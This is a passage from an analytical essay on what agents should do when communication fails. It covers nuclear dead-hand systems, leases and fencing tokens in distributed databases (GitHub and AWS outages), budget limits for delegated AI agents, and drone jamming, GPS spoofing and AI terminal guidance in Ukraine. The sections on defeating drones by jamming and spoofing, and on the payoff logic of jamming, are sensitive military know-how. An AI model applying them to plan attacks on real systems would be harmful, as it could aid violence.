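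Secrecy does the most damage to the deterrence argument, because a threat the enemy has never heard of cannot influence him. Yarynich called it "utter stupidity" to keep the system secret, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). But the Soviet government was secretive by habit and feared that Americans who knew about the system could disable it, according to Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). If the system was partly meant to calm Soviet leaders, that purpose didn't require telling anyone abroad. Feaver and Geers describe the same trade-off for predelegation, where revealing some of the policy strengthens deterrence but revealing too much shows an enemy how to defeat it. The British practice of publicising the letters and hiding their contents is probably the best compromise among these cases. Belyakov's memo went further and proposed telling the adversary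 when the automatic system was switched on. The announcement might have deterred a decapitating strike, but in a tense week it could also have looked like preparation for war.

Unauthorised use is harder to guard against, because an officer who can retaliate without orders can also fire first without them. Defenders reply that the holders are few and carefully chosen, and that none is known to have abused the authority, though that record covers a period without nuclear war. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) examines what would happen after a first limited American strike. A president who feared losing contact might release a universal code that unlocks every land- and submarine-based missile. A submarine crew that then lost touch could fire again without further authority, even if the president had since agreed to a ceasefire. Changing the codes often takes a full day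 at a land missile base, and for submarines it may have to wait until they return to port, days or weeks later. *Right of Launch* concludes that no command system can be flexible enough for such a war and also rule out unauthorised launch. It recommends relying less on limited nuclear strikes.

### Calls to revive the idea

Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and now deputy head of the country's Security Council, brought up the Dead Hand on 31 July 2025 during an online quarrel with President Trump. He advised Trump to remember how dangerous the "non-existent" system could be. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response, although Medvedev had not revealed whether the system still works or who controls it. A half-denied system can still frighten an opponent, but the opponent does not know what would set it off and so cannot tell which actions to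 avoid.

The United States has no automatic trigger. From the 1960s to the end of the Cold War it had command rockets much like Perimeter's, but a person still had to decide to use them, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains. In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the War on the Rocks essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give an order. They suggested an artificial intelligence system that would detect the attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. They repeated the case in 2024.

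Perimeter allowed its operators to wait for explosions, but their proposed system would have to act on the warning itself, because it is meant to beat a short warning time. That kind of evidence proved false in 1962 and 1983. The system would also need to recognise a kind of attack that has never happened, so its designers would have to train and test it on simulations. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in 2019 that he strongly supported military AI but that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. Several nuclear powers have since pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

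Lowther and McGiffin are right that shorter warning times weaken the existing arrangements, and Blair, who opposed launching on warning, agreed with much of their analysis. He proposed a command network that could survive an attack, so that the president or a successor could decide how to respond afterward. Such a network would be slow and expensive to build, and if it failed, the country would again have to choose between relying on a trusted officer and relying on a machine.

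## The case for permission that expires

A submarine crew with a universal unlock code keeps its authority until a message withdraws it, and that message may never arrive. Database engineers avoid this problem with leases, which expire unless someone renews them.

Trains and drones that stop after a long silence limit themselves in a similar way. But a permission with a known end also helps other agents, because they can work out when the silent agent must have stopped and appoint a successor without reaching it. Supporters accept that nobody does the job until the successor takes over. They argue that for most exclusive jobs, the harm from two agents working at once (H) is much larger than the harm from a gap of a few seconds (M).

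### Two servers in charge

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps records of users and discussions in databases. In each database, one server, the primary, accepts changes, and other servers copy them. GitHub (2018) lists split brain, in which two primaries accept changes at once, as one of the dangers to plan for when a primary fails.

The harm appears when the two sides reconnect. Suppose an account holds £100 and its owner withdraws £80 on each side of a partition. Each server has recorded one valid withdrawal, but the account is £60 overdrawn, and no way of merging the records will bring the money back.

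In GitHub's earlier system, the old primary server was supposed to give up its network address before the new one claimed it. But a server that needs replacing has usually crashed or become unreachable, so it may not respond. If it kept the address, both servers claimed it, and each user reached whichever was closer on the network. GitHub replaced this system with one that needs no cooperation from the old primary.

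### Why two halves cannot both have a majority

In a quorum system, a group may choose a leader only with votes from more than half its members, and each member may vote for only one candidate per round. Any two majorities share at least one member. In a group of five, for example, two separate majorities of three would need six members. So at most one part of the group can choose a leader, however the network splits.

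The total used in a vote must include members that nobody can reach. If a network split and each side counted only the members it could hear, both would find that everyone agreed. In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) replied to a reader who asked whether to check how many servers were running before a vote. He explained that if three out of five have crashed, the total is still five and the other two cannot act. The voters don't need to know why a member is silent, because a crash, a broken cable and a refusal all count as a missing vote.

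Suppose each member is out of reach 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Members | Votes needed | Members the group can lose | Chance that no majority is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | about 1 in 100,000 |

Adding a fourth member makes a stoppage more likely, because the group needs one more vote and can still lose only one member. These figures understate the risk if the members share a building, where one power cut could remove them all. GitHub therefore spread its voting servers over several data centres, so that a majority would remain if any one centre dropped out.

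Voting stops a group from choosing two new leaders, but it does not stop the old one from acting. A primary cut off with a minority of the voters may keep accepting changes after the majority has replaced it.

### Leases

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed the method so that workstations could keep local copies of files without using outdated ones. When a workstation fetches a file, the server grants it a lease, promising that nobody will change the file for, say, 10 seconds without the workstation's approval. The workstation can reuse its copy without asking during that time, but afterward it must check with the server. If someone wants to install a new version and a leaseholder doesn't answer, the server waits until that lease expires. Several workstations can hold leases on one file, but for an exclusive job the server grants only one lease at a time, with the same timing.

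Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, in which a workstation could use its copy of a file until the server told it about a change. If the server couldn't reach the workstation, it allowed the change anyway. The workstation might then use the old version until it next contacted the server, which it did at least every ten minutes.

A lease is safe only if the holder stops using it before it expires on the server. The holder therefore has to subtract the grant's delivery time and an allowance for clock error from the granted term. With a 10-second lease, a delay of 0.05 seconds and an allowance of 0.1 seconds, it can use the lease for 9.85 seconds after the grant arrives. A holder that doesn't know the delay can count from when it sent its request, since the server cannot have granted the lease earlier. The holder should also start only tasks it can finish in time, so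 in this example it must start a 4-second task within the first 5.85 seconds.

If the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, two agents may act at once. The opposite errors only make the holder stop early and send extra messages. The clocks do not have to show the same time, as long as there is a known limit on how fast or slow each can run.

Suppose a lease lasts 10 seconds and clocks can run up to 10 per cent fast or slow. If the holder's clock is slow, it may count 10 seconds when about 11.1 have passed, while a server with a fast clock may count 10 seconds when only 9.1 have passed. To be safe, the server must count to L × (1 + d) / (1 − d), where L is the length of the lease and d is the largest clock error. That is about 12.2 seconds here, or 10.2 seconds if the largest error is 1 per cent.

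Both sides can then act correctly without exchanging another message. Gray and Cheriton call this the ability to "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication". The two generals needed the last messenger to get through, but a lease works even if the message granting it is lost. The only harm is that the server waits a few seconds for an unused lease to expire.

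Many systems combine leases with voting. Suppose five servers elect a leader with a 10-second lease, which it must keep renewing with the agreement of a majority. If a partition leaves the leader with only one other server, it cannot renew, so it stops when its own clock reaches 10 seconds. The three servers on the other side wait until their clocks reach 12.3 seconds and then elect a new leader.

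Longer leases need fewer renewals, but they make everyone wait longer when a holder disappears. Gray and Cheriton found that short leases save almost as much traffic as long ones. In their measurements, a 10-second lease cut file-checking traffic to a tenth of what it would have been if workstations had checked every time. Total server traffic was within 5 per cent of what it would have been with a lease that never expired. However, they measured a single workstation recompiling a program, and calculated the effect of sharing files among more workstations.

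A server that crashes and restarts must also honour the leases it granted before the crash. The simplest method is to store the length of the longest lease it has granted, then refuse all changes for that long after a restart.

### Fencing tokens

A lease relies on its holder noticing when it expires, but a program can pause without detecting the pause. Many programs occasionally stop to free unused memory, usually briefly, though Kleppmann cites cases that lasted several minutes. When a program resumes, it continues from the same line of code, even though its lease may have expired long ago.

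In Kleppmann's example, two programs try to change the same file. A lock service grants each program a lease with a number, called a fencing token, that increases with every lease. The first program receives token 33 and then pauses until its lease has expired. The second receives token 34 and writes to the file. When the first program resumes and sends its change with token 33, the storage server rejects it because it has already accepted a write with token 34. The server has to check the token on every write.

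Checking the lease just before writing doesn't help, because the program may pause between the check and the write. The network can also delay the request. Kleppmann mentions a failure at GitHub in which the network held up messages for about 90 seconds. HBase, a widely used database, once had this fault.

Each new lease must have a higher number than the last. With only random labels, the storage server could not tell whether an unfamiliar label belonged to a new holder or to an old one that had paused before its first write.

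One of Kleppmann's readers found a gap in the method. If both programs pause and the first resumes before the second has written anything, the storage server has not yet received 34, so it accepts the change labelled 33 and later accepts 34 as well. If the second program read the file before the first changed it, its write may erase that change. Kleppmann agreed that this looked risky. A new holder could close the gap by registering its number with the storage server before reading anything, so that the server would then refuse 33.

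### The argument over Redlock

Kleppmann wrote his essay to criticise Redlock, a locking method that Salvatore Sanfilippo designed for Redis, the data store he created. A program using Redlock asks several independent Redis servers, typically five, for the same lock, and holds it if a majority grant it before too much of the lock's time has passed. Redlock combines a quorum with a lease but has no fencing token.

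Kleppmann also objected that Redlock depends on clocks. Suppose one program gets the lock from servers A, B and C, and then C's clock jumps forward, so that the lock on C expires early. A second program can now get the lock from C, D and E. Any two majorities must share a server, but here the shared server, C, has granted the lock to both programs. Kleppmann recommended established voting methods such as Raft and Paxos, in which bad timing can cause delays but never a wrong decision.

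Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez (2016), replied the next day that programs only need to measure a short interval to within, say, 10 per cent, which ordinary computers can do if nobody resets their clocks. He agreed that Redis should switch to a type of clock that nobody can set forwards or back. He also pointed out that Kleppmann had left out a step in which a program, after collecting its votes, checks the time again and gives up the lock if too much has passed. Delays while it is collecting votes therefore do no harm. Kleppmann admitted he had missed this, but noted that a program can still pause after the second check. Sanfilippo agreed, and said this was true of every lock that expires.

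Their deeper disagreement was about fencing tokens. Sanfilippo found it strange to assume that the storage server can always sort out conflicts. He argued that if it can, the programs hardly need a strong lock, and that people need locks most when nothing else guards the resource, such as when a program moves physical objects or uses another company's service. According to *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later summary on Sanfilippo's website, both men accept that tokens give a stronger guarantee where the resource can check them.

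Asking what would happen if the lock failed, as Kleppmann does, is probably the best way for a designer to choose a method. If two programs would merely do the same calculation, the company pays a few cents more and Redlock is more than it needs. If they could corrupt a patient's drug record, the company should not rely on clocks alone. Sanfilippo's objection still applies to resources that cannot check a number.

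### GitHub, October 2018

At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance work cut off GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast for 43 seconds. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), the voting servers on the West Coast and in a separate East Coast site still formed a majority and moved the primaries to the West Coast, as their settings required.

The old primaries had meanwhile accepted a few seconds of changes that never reached the west, including 954 on one of the busiest groups of servers. GitHub had written four months earlier that programs inside a cut-off data centre could still write to a primary there. The company was working on a way to shut down such a primary from inside the centre, but it still expected a short split brain and thought that preventing one completely would cost too much.

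When the link came back, programs began writing to the west. Each side now had changes that the other lacked, so engineers could not switch back without endangering more than half an hour of new changes in the west. GitHub chose to protect those changes, although programs in the east could not work properly with a database on the other side of the country. Engineers rebuilt the eastern databases from backups, some of them several terabytes, and users had degraded service for 24 hours and 11 minutes. GitHub says it lost no user data, but its staff were still reconciling the stranded changes by hand when it published its analysis on 30 October.

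Leases could have prevented part of this. With a 60-second lease, the eastern primaries would have kept their permission through the 43-second break, and no failover would have happened. But after every real crash, the successor would have had to wait for the lease to expire, whereas GitHub's system normally replaced a primary in 10 to 13 seconds. With a 5-second lease, the west would have taken over only after the eastern primaries had lost their permission. Even then, the last changes made in the east would have been missing from the west unless the primary had waited for a copy to reach another data centre before confirming each change. GitHub's primaries waited up to half a second for a copy, normally in the same data centre, and then confirmed the change anyway.

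GitHub afterwards decided to stop its software from automatically moving primary databases between regions. GitHub could cope with a change of primary within a region, but the sudden distance between its programs and the database had caused much of the damage.

### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon's outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 began with the kind of pause Kleppmann had described. The outage affected DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns names into network addresses. One Amazon program regularly writes a new plan listing these addresses, and three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently so that the work continues if one copy fails.

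Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how one Enactor passed this check and then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, another applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its outdated one, which the clean-up deleted because it was so old. This left DynamoDB's main name in the region without any addresses and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. Customers had trouble reaching the service for almost three hours.

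The Enactors did not use a lock, but a fencing token would have addressed the same fault. The plans were already ordered by generation, so a check at each update could have blocked any plan older than the one in place.

The same event also showed a drawback of expiry. In Amazon's cloud, a management program holds a lease on each physical server that runs customers' virtual machines, and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so the leases began to expire. Virtual machines that were already running kept running, but a server without a lease could not take new ones.

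DynamoDB recovered at 2:25 a.m., and the management program then tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. The outage had lasted under three hours, and restoring the leases took another three. Expiring permission is safer if agents can renew it without depending on the service they are waiting for.

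### Budgets for delegated AI agents

A user may let an AI agent spend up to $500, and that agent may divide the budget among other agents it delegates to. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how such a group can overspend even if no agent receives more than its share.

In their example, a coordinator is allowed to make two payments and gives workers A and B permission to make one each. B pays. A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator waits, decides that A has failed and takes back A's permission. B uses it to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through.

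| Step | Units left if a timeout gives a refund | Payments made | Units left if a doubtful payment counts as spent | Payments made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B receive one unit each | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends its payment and hears nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The coordinator stops waiting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B asks to pay again | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 (refused) |
| A's payment goes through | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

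A longer timeout would not solve this, because the confirmation can always arrive later still.

An ordinary lease doesn't solve the problem either. Zhu and Wang let permissions expire, which stops a worker from starting new payments. But expiry isn't evidence that an earlier payment failed, so it never returns money to the budget. The money stays reserved until a receipt shows that the payment went through or the system has proof that it never will. If neither arrives, the coordinator can write the money off permanently.

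The proof has to come from a gateway, a checkpoint through which every payment must pass. The gateway can raise the minimum number it accepts, as with a fencing token, to refuse late requests from the old worker. But it may have accepted the payment before the number went up and still be carrying it out, so it must also certify that it never accepted that payment. A unique label on each request helps with the simpler problem of an agent that gets no reply and sends the same payment twice, but it does not stop two different payments from using the same money.

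Workers that lose contact can safely keep spending only if each already has its own share. Otherwise, two workers on either side of a partition may both see one unit left and both spend it. If the coordinator splits $500 equally among five workers, each can safely spend its $100 without contact, but one that needs $150 must stop, even if the others have spent nothing. Zhu and Wang accept that a worker that has used up its share and never regains contact may have to refuse further spending forever.

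They tested the design with a systematic search of small cases and with two database programs that they crashed at moments likely to cause errors. Spending stayed within the budget in every case they tried, and the tests caught a version they had altered to give refunds on timeout. But they did not test live AI models or a working business system, and their proofs assume that every payment goes through the gateway. An agent that has a company credit card number could bypass it.

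### Jobs and targets that do not fit

When a network splits, the smaller side has to stop work, even if its servers have no faults and its users can't reach any others. If five servers split into groups of two, two and one, all of them stop, because no group has a majority. Stopping is right when two agents acting at once would do more harm than none acting, as with an account or a shared file. But a cut-off agent should still ring a fire alarm, because two agents ringing it at once do no harm, and people may die if none does.

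Weapons raise the problem Sanfilippo saw with physical objects. A storage server can reject an outdated program, but a bunker cannot reject a missile whose launch order has been replaced by a newer one. The attacker's launcher could check order numbers before firing, but if it has also lost contact, it won't have received the newer number.

That leaves two limits that a weapon can apply without a link. It must not attack after a set time or outside a set area. US policy on autonomous weapons already calls for both. The time limit works like a lease and is easy to apply, since an ordinary quartz clock typically drifts by only a second or two a day. The area limit is harder to apply because a drone whose satellite navigation fails may be unable to determine its position.

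Anyone who relies on such a time limit must also allow for missiles already in flight. If a drone may attack a building until 14:00 and its missile takes 90 seconds to arrive, soldiers should wait until 14:01:30, plus an allowance for clock error, before entering. If the soldiers arrive early, at 13:50, a drone that has lost contact still has permission to attack. A shorter limit would reduce that danger, but the drone would also give up sooner on attacks its commander still wanted.

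## When an opponent causes the silence

When links fail by accident, a designer can estimate how often and choose a default to suit. In war, the enemy can choose when a link breaks. Once they know what a drone or a unit does when it receives no signal, they can trigger that behavior whenever it helps them by jamming the signal, which blocks it. They can also spoof the signal by sending a false one that the receiver accepts as genuine, such as a forged order or a false satellite position.

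### What an enemy can gain from each default

A jammer gains the most from forces that stop or go home when they lose contact, because he can turn back a whole fleet for the cost of some electricity. Railways can accept this weakness because few people gain from stopping a train.

A unit that keeps following its last order when communication fails is harder to stop by jamming, but the jammer can still keep new information from reaching it. Suppose a company is marching to seize a bridge and the defenders prepare an ambush. If headquarters finds out, it will call the company back, so the defenders jam the radio. The company keeps following an order that headquarters would have cancelled.

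Under a fail-deadly plan, silence triggers retaliation, so an enemy who fears it will leave the command links alone, as the planners intended. But an enemy may jam radio links to cover an ordinary air raid without knowing that nuclear forces also use them. A third country that wanted two rivals to fight could fake the signs of an attack. Perimeter avoids most of these risks by requiring nuclear explosions as well as silence.

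An enemy who wants to end a lease by jamming must block every renewal until the lease expires. Suppose a permission lasts ten minutes and each attempt to renew it has a 20 per cent chance of getting through. If headquarters tries every two minutes, all five attempts fail about 33 per cent of the time. If it tries every 30 seconds, all twenty fail about 1 per cent of the time. If the agent takes its time from navigation satellites, a spoofer can also send a false time to end the permission early or extend it. The agent should therefore time its lease with its own clock.

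An agent can treat jamming as evidence that a target is nearby. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews. A drone that suddenly loses its signal may therefore be close to a valuable target. But an enemy who expects drones to reason this way can mislead them by putting a jammer in an empty field.

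### Why a predictable stop invites jamming

Suppose a drone attacks a vehicle worth 100 to its owner and hits 40 per cent of the time when the link works, so the owner's expected loss is 40. Jamming always breaks the link, but the owner loses 5 by jamming, partly because it also grounds his own drones.

| What the drone does when jammed | Chance of a hit when jammed | Owner's loss if he jams | Owner's loss if he doesn't | His better choice |
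|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns home | 0% | 5 | 40 | Jam |
| Flies straight on | 20% | 25 | 40 | Jam |
| Finishes its attack on a target it is already tracking | 38% | 43 | 40 | Don't jam |

The owner jams whenever jamming saves him more than it costs. If drones return when jammed, jamming saves him 40 and costs 5, so he will jam every time. A planner who had seen the link fail on 2 per cent of test flights might expect 2 per cent of drones to come back, but lose nearly every mission to jamming.

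Making the drones' response to jamming unpredictable does little to deter it. If half the drones return and half finish their attacks, the owner's expected loss is 24 with jamming and 40 without, so he still jams. He stops only when more than about 92 per cent of the drones would finish. A small chance of nuclear retaliation can deter an attacker because he would lose far more than he could gain, but a jammer risks very little.

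Making jamming more dangerous for the opponent also works. A jammer has to transmit, and a weapon can home in on transmissions, as the Israeli Harpy drone has done with enemy radars since the early 1990s.

### The American drone in Iran

If a drone returns to base by default when it loses contact, an enemy who can also fake its position can capture it. In December 2011 Iran showed a largely intact American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy spy drone, on state television. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed Iranian engineer said that specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and had then fed it false satellite positions. By his account, the drone landed in Iran at what it calculated was its base in Afghanistan, and its underside was damaged because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres.

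American officials blamed a malfunction, and one told Fox News that Iran's claim to have hijacked the drone was "ludicrous". Experts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought the Iranians would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith also doubted the story that week in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011).

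The claim comes from one anonymous engineer whose government had good reason to boast, and nobody has confirmed it independently. The American explanation, a malfunction, was also incomplete because officials could not say how the drone had come down in one piece. Some Western specialists thought the method plausible, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had described how a spoofer could start from a target's true position and gradually lead it off course.

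A designer has to guard against this method whether or not Iran used it. The usual protection is a second way to determine position that the enemy cannot interfere with by radio. CSIS describes long-range Ukrainian drones that compare their camera images with stored satellite images.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

The best-known attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target while watching the drone's camera feed through goggles. They depend on radio, which both armies jam.

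*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) reports a volunteer pilot's results from six months with a Ukrainian team in the Donbas. The team hit its target and set off the charge on 43 per cent of flights. The figure falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if missions the team had to decline are included. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of flights. Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about accounted for about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 per cent.

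These figures come from one team in one sector, and most of its targets had already been hit by another weapon, but they allow a rough estimate of the effect of jamming. If the jammed flights had done as well as the rest, the team would have hit about 62 per cent of the time (43 out of 69).

Engineers responded with last-stage guidance, in which software on the drone steers the final approach. CSIS describes a widely used system, VGI-9:

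1. Before the flight, the pilot enters a code that enables targeting, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use the function.
2. If jamming interrupts the flight, the pilot switches on a "cruise control" that holds height, speed and direction until the drone is past the jammed area.
3. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and locks the system onto it.
4. The drone flies itself into the target. The pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

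Portable Russian jammers reach about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on to its target from farther away no longer needs its operator's signal when it enters their range.

CSIS reports that this guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures are based on agreement among several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies. That is weaker evidence than a count, and some of those companies sell drone software. The report also says that guided drones need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine, but this may be the same estimate in another form, since a 12 per cent success rate means about eight attempts per hit.

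The gain also depends on the pilot. CSIS puts skilled pilots' success rate at 30 to 50 per cent without guidance, so guidance would roughly double it. Jajcay's figures suggest that overcoming enemy jamming would not by itself have brought his team to 70 per cent. Guidance would also have had to correct pilots' errors, which its makers say it does. It cannot fix a charge that fails to explode, as happened on about a tenth of his flights. A "hit" can also mean striking a tank without destroying it.

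### Accounts from 2026

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, out of nearly two million. Two years later such drones were common. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) argues that guidance has largely solved the problem Jajcay described, first in FPVs and then in fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys far behind the front. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of one such drone, the American-made Hornet, in three months, and that most of its strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

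These accounts are better evidence that guidance is now widespread than of any particular hit rate. An operator with the call sign Chicago told NV, a Ukrainian news outlet, that he would not credit the rise in effectiveness to the Hornet alone, because tactics, experience and intelligence had improved too. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* includes reports of misses when the automatic lock failed to allow for small obstacles. It also says the Hornet's cameras pick up targets at 300 to 500 metres on average. A jammer with a reach of 300 metres would leave little margin, and none at the lower end of the cameras' range.

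Agents can also lose communication without any action by an opponent. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says the Hornet can lose its Starlink connection during sharp turns or steep dives, according to 24 Канал's *Українські дрони можуть працювати за умов глушіння зв'язку та роботи РЕБ* (2026). Software that completes the dive is useful whether the opponent or the drone's own maneuver broke the connection.

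The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) judged in July that Russian jamming had not kept pace. But George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to neutralise the Ukrainian advantage within about six months, according to 24 Канал's *За переломом у війні на користь України стоять дрони нового покоління*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Russia could respond without breaking a link, by spreading out its depots, hanging nets and bringing up more air defences.

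### Control by cable

A drone can also trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to its pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), fibre-optic drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

With the cable, the designer is again planning mainly for accidents. The cable can snag or tangle, so the drone cannot easily circle or double back, but the pilot usually learns nothing about the enemy's plans from a break. Stopping or landing by default then rewards nobody for causing the break.

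Cost and range limit the use of fibre-optic cable. Jajcay reported that 10 kilometres of it roughly doubled a drone's price and that several pilots he knew resisted using it. The price of good fibre has since risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, according to UA.News' *Rosja uzyskała przewagę nad Ukrainą w zakresie zakupów światłowodów do dronów*, citing the Financial Times. One manufacturer puts the fibre for a 30-kilometre drone at almost $1,000, and some makers prefer a Starlink terminal at about $300. China produces more than half the world's fibre, so switching from radio to cable makes drone operators dependent on a supplier.

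### Finishing an attack and choosing a new target

A drone that keeps flying after it loses its link may be finishing an attack on a target that a person chose, or it may be choosing a target itself. Acting alone carries different risks in the two cases.

The difference is largely how long ago a person made the decision. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, so little can change between the pilot's choice and the strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before it arrives. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of more than 300 square kilometres. If the swarm hunts for them, its software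 has to decide which vehicles belonged to the formation.

An enemy who jams the link can also exploit that search by setting out decoys or moving among civilian traffic, while no person can correct the drone. CSIS says that AI recognition can see through decoys and camouflage, but that developers must keep retraining it as the enemy adapts.

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used drones smuggled deep into Russia to attack airfields. Operators selected the targets, and the drones could continue after losing their signal. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can select targets itself. In Libya, a Turkish Kargu-2 may have attacked retreating forces without a data link, but its manufacturer disputes that it acted autonomously.

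Ukraine officially says it fields no weapon that chooses and attacks targets without a person. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a drone developer's claim that drones in one test had full authority to select and kill, but Kyiv has not confirmed the claim. Reporters who asked about the Hornet could not establish what part AI played in the decision to strike, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a person or the drone chose the target.

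Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, defends letting a weapon find its own target where communications fail. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he argues that a person exercises judgement by authorising the attack and launching the weapon, as with existing radar-guided missiles that nobody can call back. The argument is most convincing for bombers or warships, which are hard to confuse with anything else. He accepts that it is harder to show that software can accurately target individual people or judge whether someone is a combatant.

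### Stronger links or more autonomy

Critics of autonomy prefer to keep the operator in contact with the drone. A stronger link reduces both kinds of mistake, because the operator can still order or cancel an attack. Autonomy reduces missed coordination but doesn't help the operator recall a drone whose target has surrendered.

Authentication is the cheapest improvement. As with the bombers' attack orders, a code can stop an enemy from forging a message, and a number or time in the message stops him from replaying an old one, so he can cause silence but cannot give instructions. The FPVs Jajcay flew used unencrypted analogue signals. He expected the connection to improve as transmitters and receivers matured, and thought relay drones could also help, but frequency-hopping radios were still rare in FPVs when he wrote. Skydio, an American manufacturer, learned the value of changing frequency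 when its older fixed-frequency drones failed in Ukraine. Shield AI's V-BAT, which hops between frequencies, passed a test against seven powerful jammers and later flew 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located an air-defence battery. The V-BAT also carried software for flying without satellite navigation, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the radio.

UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* summarises an investigation by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua, which credits the improved accuracy of Russian glide bombs to antennas that separate real satellite signals from jamming. In one area in 2025, the bombs hit the tree lines where troops shelter 1.3 times as often as random bombing would. In another area in 2026, they hit tree lines from nearly 2 to about 3.5 times as often as random bombing would. The comparison covers two different places, so tactics or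 better intelligence could explain part of the change, but the improvement did not require software that chooses targets.

In the earlier payoff table, a stronger link would have to defeat the jammer at least seven times in eight before jamming a drone that returns by default stopped being worthwhile. That is difficult close to the target. In open air, radio power falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a jammer 200 metres from the drone arrives 2,500 times as strong as one from an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. Hills and buildings can also block the signal to a drone flying near the ground. Locking onto a target the pilot has already chosen is probably better for the last few hundred metres, and a stronger link is better for the rest of the flight.

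The owner of a link can also cut it. Restrictions on American satellite services exposed Ukraine's dependence on them in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026). Encryption and frequency hopping cannot stop a provider from withdrawing service, so even a drone with an excellent radio needs a default action for when it loses contact.

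## Whether drone swarms can coordinate without a link

A drone that has lost contact with its operator can still fly into a target it is already tracking. A group of drones must also divide the targets among its members, and a jammer can cut the links between drones as well as the link to the operator. The group can then carry on only if each drone can tell which target is its own without hearing from the others.

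Ideally, only one drone attacks each target. A second drone causes no direct harm, unlike a second primary server, but it may leave another target without a drone. Designers can therefore accept some duplicate attacks if this saves the drones from circling while they wait for an answer.

### Ten drones and ten targets

In the simplest method, the planner gives each drone its own target before launch, so the drones need no messages after take-off. For example, ten drones that cannot communicate with or see one another could each be assigned a different one of ten targets, if one drone is enough to destroy a target.

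If ten drones each pick one of ten targets at random, each drone has a 90 per cent chance of passing over any given target. All ten pass over it with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. On average, three or four targets escape while others get two or three drones. If drone 1 instead has orders to attack target 1, drone 2 to attack target 2 and so on, no target escapes.

Now suppose the enemy shoots down three drones on the way. If the other seven choose targets at random, they leave 0.9^7, or about 48 per cent, of the targets untouched on average, while the fixed plan leaves 30 per cent. The fixed plan cannot do worse than random choice here, whichever drones are lost, because the seven survivors all have different targets and so hit seven, the most that seven single-use drones can hit. Random choice does as well only if all seven happen to pick different targets, about 6 per cent of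 the time.

Seven surviving drones can hit only seven targets, but if they could see or hear one another, they could choose which seven. Suppose one target is a radar worth 10 and the other nine are worth 1 each. The fixed plan leaves targets worth 5.7 unhit on average, because the enemy is as likely to shoot down the drone assigned to the radar as any other. Survivors that knew which drones were missing could hit the radar and leave three lesser targets, worth 3 in total.

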